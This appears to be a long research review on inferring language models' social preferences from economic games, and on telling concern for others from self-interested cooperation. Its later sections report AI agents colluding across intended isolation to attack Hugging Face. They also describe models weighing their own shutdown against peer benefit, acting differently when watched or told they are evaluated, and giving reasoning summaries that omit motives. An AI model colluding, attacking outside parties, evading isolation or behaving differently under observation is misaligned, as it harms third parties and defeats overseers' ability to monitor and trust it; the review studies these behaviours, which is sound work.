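But suppose the partner copies the agent's last move. A token contributed now makes the partner contribute one more token in the next round, which brings the agent 0.8. If a token in the next round is worth d tokens to the agent today, a wholly selfish agent contributes when 0.8 × d is more than 0.6, or when d is above 0.75. A contribution could therefore come from an agent that gives its partner a lot of weight or none.

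A combination of the two can also explain a contribution. An agent with a w of 0.3 and a d of 0.5 meets neither condition but still contributes. Its own payoff changes by −0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.2. The partner's changes by 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5, since the partner loses 0.6 by contributing a token in the next round. The weighted sum is 0.7 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.01, which is just above zero, so the agent contributes. The agent may also have contributed for reasons unrelated to w or d. It may have wrongly expected the partner to copy it, repeated its previous move out of habit, or chosen its contribution at random.

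More observations help if they come from situations where a selfish planner and an agent with a w of 0.5 would act differently. In the last round there are no later rounds to influence, so the selfish planner keeps its tokens while the other agent still contributes. The two also differ against a partner who contributes a fixed amount whatever happens. Fifty more early rounds against the copying partner would be much less useful.

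### Working backwards from play

Inverse game theory infers what players want from how they play, the reverse of the usual approach in game theory. *Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2011) gave an early formulation, in which the researcher sees the players' behaviour but not their rewards.

One trivial solution to the problem is a player who values every outcome at zero, which is compatible with any behaviour because all moves are then equally good. Multiplying all of a player's values by ten also doesn't change which moves are best. *Inverse Game Theory* (Kuleshov and Schrijvers, 2016) therefore requires the values to add up to 1, and then computes the set of all values that would make the observed play sensible. The smaller this set is, the more confident a researcher can be about the player's values. For example, if the agent that looks one round ahead contributes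 when a token costs 0.6 and brings the partner 0.8, but stops when it costs 0.7 and brings 0.75, its w lies between 0.43 and 0.48.

Real players are less tidy and sometimes choose the worse option. The usual way to allow for this is a quantal response model, which *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (2021) uses to infer people's preferences from repeated games. It makes the probability of each action proportional to

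exp (lambda × expected payoff of the action)

where lambda is the player's precision. At a lambda of 0 the player chooses at random, and as lambda grows, the player picks the best action more and more reliably.

Errors of this kind can be useful to the researcher, because someone who always picks the better of two options never reveals how much better it is. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2022) call this "the blessing of bounded rationality" in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*. If someone picks the better option 90 percent of the time, we can calculate the difference in value, provided that we know lambda. The odds are 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2, so at a lambda of 2 the better option is worth 1.1 units more. At a lambda of 4, the same choices imply a difference of only 0.55, so a wrong value of lambda gives a wrong estimate of the preference.

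A researcher must also make an assumption about what players expect of each other. In the equilibrium version of the quantal response model, each player correctly anticipates the others' mistakes. Other versions make different assumptions, and *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) describes choosing among them as a central challenge.

### What the Preference-Behavior Model contains

In October 2026, Abels and colleagues applied this approach to language models. Their Preference-Behavior Model has one part for what an agent values and another for how it gets from values to actions. The first part is a utility function:

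utility = material weight × [(1 − altruism) × own payoff + altruism × partner's payoff] − inequality weight × payoff gap + environmental weight × environmental outcome

The environmental outcome is a benefit or harm that the game reports separately from anyone's earnings. The altruism parameter runs from 0 (only the agent's own payoff counts) to 1 (only the partner's does). The inequality weight can be negative, which describes an agent that likes large gaps between payoffs. The absolute values of the three weights (material, inequality and environmental) add up to 1. The researchers need this restriction because otherwise doubling all the weights and halving lambda would leave every choice unchanged.

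An agent might have a material weight of 0.5, an altruism of 0.2, and weights of 0.25 each on inequality and the environment. If it gets 12 tokens, its partner gets 8 and the environmental outcome is 4, its utility is 0.5 × (0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 8) − 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 4 = 5.6. If both get 10 and the environmental outcome stays the same, its utility is 6.0, so the agent would give up 2 tokens to make the payoffs equal. The researchers divide these utilities by 10, the number of tokens a player receives each round, to get 0.56 and 0.60.

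The second part of the model has five parameters. A discount factor reduces the value of future rounds in every decision. A separate parameter is the chance that the agent ignores the future in a particular decision, which the researchers call one-step planning. Precision (lambda, though the paper uses another letter) works as described above. A repetition bias makes the agent more or less likely to repeat its last action. The fifth parameter is the chance that the agent lapses and picks an action at random, with every action equally likely. Lapses differ from low precision because an imprecise agent still makes large mistakes less often than small ones.

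For each way of planning, the probability of an action is proportional to

exp (lambda × value of the action + repetition bias if it repeats the last action)

and the model combines the two ways of planning with the lapses:

probability = (1 − lapse rate) × [(1 − s) × p(planning ahead) + s × p(one step)] + lapse rate / number of actions

where s is the chance of one-step planning.

The selfish agent with the copying partner can serve as an example if we limit its choice to contributing 10 tokens or none. In the experiment, it can contribute any whole number from 0 to 10. Contributing 10 tokens costs the agent 6 tokens now and earns it 8 in the next round. With a discount factor of 0.9, this is worth −6 + 7.2 = 1.2 tokens, or 0.12 in the model's units. If the agent looks only one step ahead, contributing is worth −6 tokens, or −0.6 in the model's units. At a lambda of 10, the agent contributes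 with a probability of 77 percent when it plans ahead and 0.2 percent when it doesn't. If s is 0.2 and the lapse rate is 0.1, the overall probability is 60 percent. If the agent also contributed in the previous round and has a repetition bias of 1, the overall probability rises to 70 percent.

A selfish agent can contribute most of the time, and an observer who assumed that it made no errors and did not plan ahead would conclude that it was quite generous.

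### Estimating both parts together

The researchers use Bayesian inference to estimate everything at once, including how an agent plans and what it values. This method starts with a probability for each possible explanation of the agent's choices, then raises or lowers it according to how well the explanation predicts them.

Suppose an agent is either generous or a selfish planner, and each explanation starts with a probability of 50 percent. Either type would contribute to the copying partner with a probability of 0.9, so ten such contributions leave these probabilities unchanged. In the last round, a generous agent would contribute with a probability of 0.9 and a selfish planner with a probability of 0.1. If the agent contributes, the probability that it is generous rises to 90 percent.

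The real model allows a continuum of explanations, each with its own values for the weights, discount factor, lambda and other parameters. A computer draws thousands of these explanations, roughly in proportion to their probability. The median altruism value across the draws is the estimate, and the spread shows the uncertainty. If low altruism and poor planning could each explain the same small contributions, the draws include both explanations and the range for altruism stays wide.

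When choices do not distinguish between two explanations, the starting probabilities affect the estimates. Abels and colleagues start with every level of altruism equally likely, but they favour agents that plan well and rarely lapse. Their starting distribution for the discount factor puts about 68 percent of the probability above 0.75, the level at which the selfish agent in the example begins to contribute. Favouring such agents is reasonable, since otherwise almost any choice could count as a mistake, but it means that the estimates reflect these assumptions as well as the models' choices.

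### Three dilemmas and fifteen elicitation tasks

The experiment used three recent but fairly small open-weight models: Google's Gemma 4 31B, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B. Each played three social dilemmas of one to five rounds, with 10 new tokens per round.

The first was the public goods game. The second was a collective-risk dilemma, in which the two players may lose some of the tokens they kept unless their joint contributions reach a threshold. The third was a common-pool resource dilemma, in which both players put effort into extracting from a shared stock. Each player's effort lowers the return on the other's, and the stock collapses if they take too much.

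For each game, the researchers drew 500 scenarios that varied the number of rounds, the players' starting wealth, the returns, the environmental stakes and the partner's behaviour. They did this to help distinguish between possible explanations of an agent's choices. In some settings of the public goods game, for example, contributions help the partner but harm the environment, so an agent that gives weight to the partner's interests will tend to contribute more than one that gives weight to the environment.

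In the collective-risk dilemma, too, a selfish player should sometimes contribute. Suppose a player has 10 tokens, and missing the threshold brings a 50 percent risk of losing half of what the player has kept. A player who contributes nothing loses 2.5 tokens on average when the group misses the threshold. If the partner leaves a shortfall of 2 tokens, a selfish player should cover it. If the shortfall is 3, a selfish player should accept the risk, and a player who covers it anyway is giving weight to something besides its own earnings.

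A program played the partner. Depending on the scenario, it always contributed the same amount, copied the model's last move, or punished low contributions for one round. Some games included further rules. The prompt told the model which rule the partner followed. Otherwise, as the opening example shows, the researchers would have had to guess what each model expected the partner to do.

They ran every game with 24 persona profiles, and once more in a control condition with no persona. Twenty-three have a definite target in the model's terms, such as "all weight on the environment" or "half on own payoff, half on equality". The last describes an agent that is indifferent to everything. The prompts express these priorities in words, without numbers. Models played 100 of the scenarios ten times and the rest once, which makes 1,400 plays per game, model and condition, or about 315,000 in all.

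The same models with the same personas separately completed 15 elicitation tasks, with 220 menus in total. Ten are established instruments, including the slider measure of social value orientation, and the researchers designed the other five. They fitted the same utility function to these choices. A one-shot choice among fixed outcomes involves no planning, so they included only precision and lapses as sources of error.

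### Generous in menus, selfish in games

Without a persona, all three models put about equal weight on their own payoff and the other person's in the elicitation tasks, but their estimated altruism was close to zero in all three games.

The gap is large enough to change the predicted behaviour. In a public goods game where contributing a token costs the agent 0.45 and gives its partner 0.60, values within the range the researchers used, the threshold for an agent that looks one round ahead is again 0.43. If we leave the environment aside, an agent with an altruism of one half would contribute everything, and one with an altruism near zero would contribute nothing.

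The weight on the environment was also high in the elicitation tasks and lower in the games, by an amount that depended on the game and the model. The weight on inequality was near zero in both the tasks and the games. This seems to conflict with Cook and colleagues' estimates, in which most models were more averse to inequality than people. The models differ, but part of the explanation may be that an agent that weighs both payoffs equally is indifferent to how a fixed sum is divided, so even the slightest dislike of inequality will move it towards an equal split.

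Generous models might still have acted less generously in the games than in the menus if they planned poorly over several rounds. The researchers therefore looked only at final rounds, which require no planning ahead. They used the parameters estimated from the elicitation tasks to predict what each model would do. In every game, all three models earned more for themselves than predicted. The difference was clearest for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they kept a lot and left their partner with little, although their menu choices implied a fairly balanced outcome. Gemma showed the same pattern more weakly.

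In the other two games, the partner often did well even though the models gave its payoff almost no weight. A selfish player still has reason to prevent a collective loss, which protects both players, and to limit extraction when taking too much lowers its own return. Judging the models by their partners' payoffs would therefore have made them look considerate in two of the three games.

It is still unclear why the models were less generous in the games. One possible reason is that a partner in a game makes choices too, unlike the passive recipient in a menu. People give less weight to the payoffs of someone who has behaved badly, and the utility function has no term for this. A model that would share with a stranger but not with a partner who contributes nothing would therefore look less altruistic in the games than in the menus. The games also involve more competing goals and longer instructions,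 which could also explain the difference. Abels and colleagues suggest varying the number of goals separately from the way the task is presented, which would test whether the number of goals matters.

Whatever the cause, the result is evidence against the common shortcut of using the slider measure to predict how a model will act in a social dilemma. The measure is fairly reliable for people, but anyone who relied on it to predict that these three models would share would have been wrong about all three.

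### How closely models follow an instructed preference

The personas provide a partial check on the method, since the researchers know what each prompt asked for. Across all the weights, the estimates correlated with the targets at 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool dilemma and 0.83 in the elicitation tasks. These are high figures, but a correlation can be high even if many of the estimates are some way off. The averages for particular targets are more informative:

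| Instructed weight | Average estimate in games | Average estimate in elicitation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism of 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Altruism of 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Inequality weight of −1 | −0.99 | −0.97 |
| Inequality weight of −0.5 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Inequality weight of 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Material weight of 1/3 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Material weight of 1/2 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Material weight of 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

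The games measured extreme weights well, but not intermediate ones. On average, they barely distinguished personas meant to put a third of their weight on money from those meant to put half on it. Results also varied with the game. A persona devoted only to the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma and 0.42 in the common-pool dilemma.

Some of these departures may come from the prompts. One profile has a target of one half for the environment, but its prompt includes the words "environmental consequences receive particularly strong consideration". A model that gave the environment 0.7 would arguably have followed this instruction better than one that gave it 0.5. Because the wording doesn't specify an exact weight, the table doesn't measure how far a model disobeyed. It does suggest that users who want an agent to balance two goals in a precise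 ratio can't rely on describing that ratio in words.

### Whether a fit carries over to new games

The estimates would be of little use if they only summarised past choices, so the researchers first tested them within the same game, by fitting the model to three quarters of the scenarios and predicting choices in the rest.

They compared the full model with simpler ones. One assumed that each agent had exactly the preferences its persona prescribed and pursued them perfectly. Another kept the prescribed preferences but fitted the planning and error parameters. A third fitted the preferences but assumed near-perfect play. The full model generally predicted better than all of them. Its advantage over the second shows that the agents' choices departed systematically from their instructions, in ways that the five kinds of mistake the model allows did not capture on their own. Its advantage over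 the third shows that ignoring mistakes also makes predictions worse.

For the harder test, the researchers fitted the model in one game and used it without adjustment to predict choices in another. They compared its predictions with those of a perfect planner that had the prescribed preferences. The transferred model usually matched or beat this planner at predicting the chosen action, even though it did not use the persona prompt. The two exceptions, both modest, were Qwen's choices in the common-pool dilemma and Muse's choices in the public goods game when the model had been fitted in the common-pool dilemma.

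The collective-risk dilemma gave the best predictions about the other two games, for every model and on every measure. Abels and colleagues suggest that this is because it resembles both. Contributing has an immediate cost, as in the public goods game, and contributing too little can ruin the outcome for everyone, as in the common-pool dilemma. If this result holds for other models, the collective-risk dilemma is probably the best choice for a developer who has time for only one game.

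There are two reasons for caution about the transfer results. First, the perfect planner is a rather weak baseline on some measures, because it assigns almost no probability to any action but the one it ranks highest and so scores very badly when that prediction is wrong. Second, results were mixed on a measure that compares the overall outcomes for both players and the environment, and every transfer from the common-pool dilemma to the public goods game did worse than the planner.

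Second, the researchers transferred the planning and error parameters along with the preferences, so a good prediction doesn't show that the preferences made it accurate. Comparing the preference estimates themselves gives better evidence. Across personas, a model's weights in one game mostly correlated about as strongly with its weights in another game as with the instructions. For inequality, the correlation between games was often stronger. Muse was the least consistent. But most of the variation in this comparison comes from the personas, whose instructions differed greatly from each other. In the control condition, the near-absence of altruism was the main result that carried over between games.

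### What happens when beliefs are unknown

All these results come from games in which the prompt stated the partner's rule. Outside the laboratory, an agent rarely knows how others will respond. Suppose the selfish agent in the opening example thinks there is a chance p that its partner copies it, and that otherwise the partner's choice doesn't depend on its own. It then contributes if p × d is above 0.75. If d is 0.9, p must be above 83 percent. An observer who doesn't know p can't work out d, and might mistake a selfish agent that expects to be copied for a generous one.

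One remedy is to ask agents what they believe about the other player. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* describes an experiment by Lu and colleagues (2025) in which GPT-4o played sequential prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and ultimatum games. In both roles, it had to state its own moves and its beliefs about the other player, and the researchers estimated its social preferences from the moves and beliefs together.

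This works only if the agent acts on the beliefs it states. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, give reasons to doubt that it does. They had three open-weight models play games with hidden information, such as a simplified poker and repeated games against an opponent with an unknown strategy. They then trained a simple statistical tool to predict the hidden information from the models' internal activations. In four of five tests, the tool's predictions were more accurate than the models' own answers when asked.

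The models would also have earned more in about 95 percent of games by acting optimally on the beliefs that the researchers decoded. Writing those beliefs into the prompt made the models' actions follow them more closely but did not consistently raise their earnings. So even a researcher who knows exactly what a model believes can't assume that it chose the best move given that belief and its preferences. Telling a model its partner's rule, as Abels and colleagues did, doesn't guarantee that the model will act on it.

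### How far the estimates depend on the assumptions

Each game and each persona was worded in only one way. Since rewording alone can change how much a model gives, some of the differences between the three games may come from how they were described. Context can also strongly affect this kind of estimate. Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, fitted a related model to eight frontier models in a simulated dispute over Greenland, and found that prompts stressing international law and Greenland's right to self-determination sharply reduced escalation.

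The utility function also rules out some familiar motives. It gives inequality the same weight whether the agent is ahead or behind. In Fehr and Schmidt's terms, beta equals altruism plus the ratio of the inequality weight to the material weight, and alpha equals that same ratio minus altruism. Because altruism can't be negative, alpha can never exceed beta, which is the reverse of what Fehr and Schmidt assumed about people. Someone with an alpha of 1 and a beta of 0.6, a typical fair-minded person in their account, would need an altruism of −0.2. If a language model had such preferences, fitting this function to its choices would misrepresent them.

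Habits outside the Preference-Behavior Model's short list of mistakes cause a similar problem. Several of the models tested in earlier experiments gave half of almost anything. The Preference-Behavior Model has no parameter for a favourite number, so if a tested model contributed 5 of 10 tokens because 5 sounds reasonable, this would appear in the fit as some mixture of preferences, low precision and repetition. Sobotka and colleagues found a comparable habit, a consistent bias towards particular action letters. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) handles this a little better in simpler games. It covers all 144 two-by-two games, and its fit has one number for how strongly a model responds to the incentive and another for its baseline tendency to choose a given action.

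Adding more kinds of mistake would not solve the underlying problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that any behaviour is compatible with any preferences, given a suitable account of how the agent turns preferences into actions. An agent that always contributes everything may want its partner to do well and be good at bringing this about. It may instead want its partner to do badly but always pick the worst action for that purpose. Or it may have no preferences and simply contribute. All three accounts predict the same choices in every possible game, so testing the agent in more scenarios cannot separate them.

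Simplicity hardly helps us choose between the two accounts, because the second is the first with two signs reversed. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that researchers need assumptions about preferences or planning that they cannot get from the behaviour itself. The Preference-Behavior Model relies on several such assumptions. One, which most of us would accept, is that lambda cannot be negative, so making an action better never makes the agent less likely to choose it. This excludes the inept ill-wisher. Abels and colleagues themselves say that joint estimation does not uniquely separate preferences from decision-making.

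*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes that no realistic account of how behaviour follows from preferences will be entirely correct. It examines, for single agents, whether a small error in such an account can produce a large error in the inferred preferences. The paper derives exact conditions under which some common accounts tolerate errors. It also cites experiments in which wrong accounts led to large errors in the inferred preferences, and better accounts led to smaller ones.

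Researchers could run a similar test here by simulating players with known weights, planning and errors, and checking whether the fit recovers them. They could then give the players a habit the model lacks, such as favouring the number 5, and measure how much the estimate of altruism changes. Abels and colleagues do not report such a test. Their personas partly serve the same purpose, but an estimate may miss a persona's target because of the language model, the wording of the prompt or the method, and we cannot tell which from the comparison.

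## Telling concern for others from self-interested cooperation

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart worked together to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some of them risked failing their own tasks to help the group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that 97 of 100 agents that joined wanted to learn how OpenAI would score their work, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or returning favours. An AI made this count, and the investigators did not check it closely.

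Observers disagree about why some agents took risks for others. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, calls it "peer altruism" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and notes that the agents did not free-ride on each other's work. But an agent that expects to fail anyway gives up little by taking a risk. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes an agent that thought its own utility might already be near zero, which made a sacrifice rational. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) think the public evidence makes it difficult to tell whether such sacrifices show that the agents valued each other's success.

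### Three reasons to cooperate

An agent may help another because it values the other's success, because the two share goals, or because it expects something in return. Only the first reason is a social preference. Helping for either of the other two reasons is instrumental cooperation.

An observer who sees only that one agent helped another can't tell whether it cares about the other or expects to benefit itself. Suppose an agent can give up 4 credits so that another agent gets 10. If it gives the other's payoff a weight of w and its own a weight of 1 − w, it helps when 10 × w is more than 4 × (1 − w), or when w is above about 0.29. An agent that gives the other's payoff no weight may also help. If the other spends a share s of its credits on goals they have in common, the agent helps when 10 × s is more than 4, or when s is above 0.4. If it instead expects the other to repay 8 credits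 with probability p, it helps when 8 × p is more than 4, or when p is above 0.5.

The three do behave differently when circumstances change:

| Why the agent helps | If the two agents' goals diverge | If nobody will learn what it chose |
|---|---|---|
| It values the other's success | Keeps helping, up to a point | Keeps helping |
| It shares the other's goals | Stops | Keeps helping |
| It expects a return | Keeps helping while the return covers the cost | Stops |

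An agent that cares about others should help only up to a point, because it also weighs its own goals. If the other agent would use its 10 credits to destroy 10 of the helper's, helping costs the helper 14 credits in all, so it should help only if w is above 0.58. Perrault and Wilder make a similar prediction about copies. An agent that helps a copy of itself out of concern for its group should continue even when the copy's reward is opposed to its own, while one that helps because copies share its goals should stop.

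One reader's reply to *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, a post about why agents gave up their own scores, suggests another explanation, that the agents had simply learned to follow instructions they found around them. If so, their sacrifices should depend on how hard other agents pressed for them, whereas the sacrifices of agents pursuing the good of the group should depend on how much they thought the group would gain. The reader found examples of both patterns in METR's report.

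Researchers can switch concern for others on and off in a simulation. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) compares self-interested agents, self-interested agents that predict their partner's actions, and agents that predict their partner's actions and value its payoff. Pairs of either of the first two kinds almost never cooperated, while pairs of the third kind settled into cooperation. Researchers know of no such switch in language models, so they have to change the situation instead.

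### When the other agent is a copy

All three explanations depend on knowing where one agent ends and another begins. For people this is usually obvious. Someone who saves for retirement is helping herself rather than being generous to another person, because she is the one who will spend the money.

Developers can copy an agent, or continue it from any point in its history. If a company copies an agent at noon, both copies remember the morning and have an equal claim to be the agent that lived through it. If one then gives the other 6 credits, we could call this a gift or compare it to moving money between two accounts. It is also unclear who would benefit if the favour were returned later. An agent that stops running when its task is done could not, although its continuation might. Perrault and Wilder point out that repeated dealings may do less to sustain cooperation among agents that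 don't care about the reputation of their continuations.

Copies of a model may also cooperate because each expects the other to choose as it does, even if neither cares about the other. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) shows how hard it is to interpret what models do when they are told they are playing themselves. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, played a public goods game in pairs for 20 rounds. Each player received 10 points per round, and each point contributed returned 0.8 points to each player. The researchers told some models that they were playing "another AI agent" and others, falsely, that they were playing themselves.

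When the prompts asked both players to put collective welfare first, models told they were playing themselves contributed less, by 0.4 to 2.8 points per round. When the prompts asked both to maximise their own payoff, they contributed more, by 2.0 to 3.3 points. The second result is consistent with self-interest, because a selfish player who expects a copy to match its contributions has reason to contribute. The first result fits neither that explanation nor greater concern for copies. After Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules each round and stopped asking for reasons, nearly all the differences shrank to less than one point and their direction varied.

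*Liquid intelligence*, an essay on the Hugging Face incident, proposes, as an unproven hypothesis, that agents have no firm boundary between self and other. When developers reward an agent for succeeding, they change the model behind every copy, and the model may never learn to treat text from another agent as different from its own. The essay also disputes that the agents were generally altruistic, since they helped other agents but not the people running the company.

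*Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* suggests a more specific cause, that OpenAI trained agents on a shared reward. Suppose five agents each score 1 for success, and each receives the sum of all five scores as its reward. An agent that lowers its own chance of success by 30 percentage points and raises each of the others' by 10 increases the expected total by 0.1, so training would reinforce the sacrifice. OpenAI says it usually means to isolate its agents, but in some training samples it lets them delegate work to each other and communicate. Agents can communicate without sharing a reward, so this only weakly supports the hypothesis.

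### Four ways to tell motives apart

Perrault and Wilder use a causal diagram to show which experiments could separate these explanations. In the diagram, an agent's choice depends on its total utility, which has a self-regarding and an other-regarding part. The self-regarding part depends on what the agent gains directly and what it gains by cooperating, which includes both shared goals and expected returns. The agent's beliefs about the other agent affect both what it gains by cooperating and how much it cares about the other.

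If an agent gives up credits for another, the cause could lie in either part of its utility. Researchers therefore need to change something that affects one part and leaves the other alone. Perrault and Wilder describe four strategies:

1. Change whether cooperation can pay off, for example by making choices public. If the agent then gives more, some of its cooperation is instrumental. This assumes that publicity does not change how much the agent cares about the other.
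2. Use a reward with little further use, such as tasks that the recipient likes doing. Giving up such a reward in a one-off choice is better evidence of concern than giving money. This assumes that the agent sees no other benefit in the recipient's having it.
3. Change the description of the other agent in a way that should not affect what cooperation brings. If the choice changes anyway, concern for the other plays a part. This assumes that the agent also sees the two descriptions as equally useful to it. If the choice stays the same, researchers learn nothing, because the agent may care equally about both.
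4. Change the description in a way that should affect what cooperation brings. If the choice stays the same, this is evidence against an instrumental motive. It assumes that no opposite change in concern cancelled out the effect. If the choice changes, either motive could be responsible.

Each assumption can fail. For example, people give less in the dictator game when they are anonymous, even though the recipient could not repay them in either case. Publicity can thus change behaviour through shame or a sense of what is proper, and a language model might take it as a hint about how to behave. Perrault and Wilder therefore recommend combining strategies that rest on different assumptions.

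To apply these strategies to the Hugging Face agents, researchers would have to run the same models again under changed conditions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to have the access needed to do this after serious incidents. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident could not query the main model involved.

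### An agent that has to pay for its upkeep

Perrault and Wilder tried out the strategies in a fictional environment where a model earns credits by completing tasks. Each instance of a model has its own balance and pays 10 credits in upkeep per round. If its balance falls below zero, it shuts down for good and its context, the text that serves as its memory, is lost. Credits are supposedly worth about a dollar each and can later go towards whatever goals the model prefers. The model chooses between two packages, each of which specifies what it and another instance will do and earn:

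| What the choice tests | Starting balances (own, other) | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the other's credits | 100, 100 | The other gets 40 | The model gets an amount that varies |
| Accepting its own shutdown | 9, 20 | The other gets 10,000 | The model gets 1 |
| Accepting the other's shutdown | 20, 9 | The model gets 100 | The other gets 1 |

An instance with 9 credits survives if it earns 1, which leaves it with zero after upkeep, but shuts down if it earns nothing, which leaves it at −1.

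A fourth kind of choice varied the tasks instead of the credits. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, preferred routine data annotation to tutoring and would forgo some credits to get it. The researchers let it choose between keeping six annotation tasks for itself and swapping one or two of them for tutoring so that the other instance could have two or four annotation tasks. Both options gave each instance 10 credits. Claude Fable 5.1 preferred variety, so it chose between more variety for itself and more for the other instance.

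Each prompt described the other instance in one of seven ways. Two descriptions called it the model's "own continuation" or a "fork" of the model, and both said it had the same weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the same context. In a third it had the same weights but a different history, and in a fourth it was a different model. In the other three, the different model had similar goals, had similar capabilities, or had mostly spent its spare resources on video games.

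There were also three settings. In the baseline, the other instance would not learn of the choice. In the public setting, future partners would see the choice. In the repeated-evaluation setting, the prompt said this was a simulated evaluation used in training and that a model's reward was the credits it accumulated, averaged over many runs.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3

In the baseline setting, Sol valued credits for its continuation, for a fork and for a model with similar goals as highly as its own. It was as likely to take 40 credits for itself as to let one of these partners have 40. This corresponds to a weight of one half in Charness and Rabin's formula if Sol gave for the other's sake. Concern for the other isn't needed to explain the result for the model with similar goals, because the prompt said that this model would spend its spare credits much as Sol would. Even a wholly selfish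 agent could therefore value those credits as highly as its own. Sol valued credits for the other partners less.

Sol often accepted its own shutdown so that its continuation could have 10,000 credits, but almost never did so to give them to anyone else, including a fork. This contrast is the main evidence of concern for others, because the descriptions of the continuation and the fork differ only in that one word. Sol valued the fork's credits one for one, so it apparently did not expect the fork to waste them. Perrault and Wilder conclude that Sol has other-regarding preferences that depend on how close the other instance seems.

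Sol also frequently let its continuation shut down in exchange for 100 credits for itself. Both choices fit an agent that maximizes the two instances' total credits, whichever instance survives. A selfish agent would do the same if it regarded its continuation as itself. Unlike "fork", the word "continuation" suggests that nothing important ends when the current instance does. The experiment shows that Sol treats its continuation differently, but not whether Sol cares about another agent or has a broad idea of itself.

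Sol was also most willing to give up preferred tasks for its continuation, which it did in nearly half of cases. This seems better evidence of concern than giving credits, because the recipient can spend credits on goals that Sol shares. But summaries of Sol's reasoning described annotation as easier or more reliable. If Sol thought easier tasks made the recipient more likely to complete its work and get paid, those tasks also had a practical use.

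When choices were public, Sol valued other instances' credits more highly and gave up more preferred tasks, so it seems to cooperate partly to gain a good reputation. Making choices public did not make it more willing to accept its own shutdown, or less willing to let others shut down.

GLM 5.3 behaved similarly. It gave some weight to keeping every kind of partner running, and about as much when its choices were private as when they were public, which suggests some concern for others. But it gave less closely related models more credits and preferred tasks when future partners could see its choices, so it too seems to have cooperated partly for its reputation.

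### Claude Fable 5.1

Fable cooperated with nearly everyone. In the baseline setting, it valued other instances' credits as much as its own, accepted its own shutdown to benefit them, refused to let them shut down, and nearly always took less varied work so that they could have more variety. It made much the same choices when they were public. Perrault and Wilder conclude that its cooperation is mostly not instrumental.

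The conclusion is well supported with respect to reputation, since Fable cooperated about as much when it had no reputation to gain. The estimate of how often Fable would shut down for its continuation when choices were public is weak, because Fable refused to answer 43 of the 48 requests, leaving only five choices to analyse.

The main exception was the partner that played video games, which Fable was more willing to let shut down. Fable may have cared less about this partner or thought it would waste the credits. The fourth strategy can't separate these explanations, because the partner's description could have changed both Fable's concern for it and what Fable expected to gain.

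### Cooperating with copies to raise the average

The repeated-evaluation setting gave models a selfish reason to cooperate with their copies. Suppose each of two copies is equally likely to be the chooser or the recipient. They earn an average of 5,000 credits each in that round if the chooser always accepts its own shutdown to give the other 10,000 credits, but only half a credit each if it always refuses. An agent that expects its copies to follow the same rule it does should therefore accept.

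Fable moved in this direction. It began to value credits for its continuation and its forks more highly than credits for others, and became more willing to let copies shut down in exchange for credits. Sol and GLM instead cooperated much less. Sol still placed some value on credits for its continuation and for a model with similar goals, and still gave up preferred tasks for its continuation. Perrault and Wilder take this as evidence that Sol and GLM's cooperation does not come from predicting their copies' behaviour. But the prompt also defined their reward as the credits they accumulated. They may have read this as an instruction to take as many credits as possible, in which case the result is only weak evidence of why they cooperated in the baseline.

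### What the models' reasoning revealed

Reading a model's reasons for cooperating would be simpler than running all these experiments. To check how well this works, Perrault and Wilder had Sol label the models' stated reasons. They reviewed 50 of the labels and agreed with 90 percent. They had GLM's full chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers, but for Sol and Fable they had only the companies' summaries of that text and the brief reason each model gave for its choice.

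They then calculated how much of a change in behaviour came from answers that mentioned the relevant motive. Suppose a model cooperates 40 percent of the time in the baseline and 60 percent when choices are public. Half of its public answers mention reputation, and the model cooperates in 76 percent of these, compared with 44 percent of the rest. The answers that mention reputation contribute 0.5 × (76 − 40) = 18 percentage points to the increase, and the rest contribute 0.5 × (44 − 40) = 2. Reading the reasoning would then have revealed nine tenths of the effect.

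In most settings, most of the change in GLM's behaviour came from answers that stated the motive. One exception was giving away preferred tasks, where GLM treated the video-game player noticeably differently from others without clearly explaining why in its reasoning. Fable's summaries were informative in most settings but missed some changes. Sol's understated several changes and left some out almost entirely. This doesn't show that Sol is less candid than GLM, because a motive could appear in the full text but not in the summary. A stated motive also may not be the real one, since a model that was going to cooperate anyway may mention reputation because it makes a good reason.

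The same method showed how often models mentioned that the situation might be a test or a simulation. The researchers labelled 400 answers from each model and counted any explicit reference, even a denial:

| Model | Baseline | Choices public | Told that it is an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 5% | 29% |

Sol mentioned it in only 4 of its 400 answers across all three settings. These figures are minimums. Even when the prompt said that this was an evaluation, more than half of GLM's answers and nearly all of Sol's didn't mention it, so not mentioning it is no evidence that a model believed the scenario was real. The gap between GLM and the others may again be partly due to how much of their reasoning the researchers could read.

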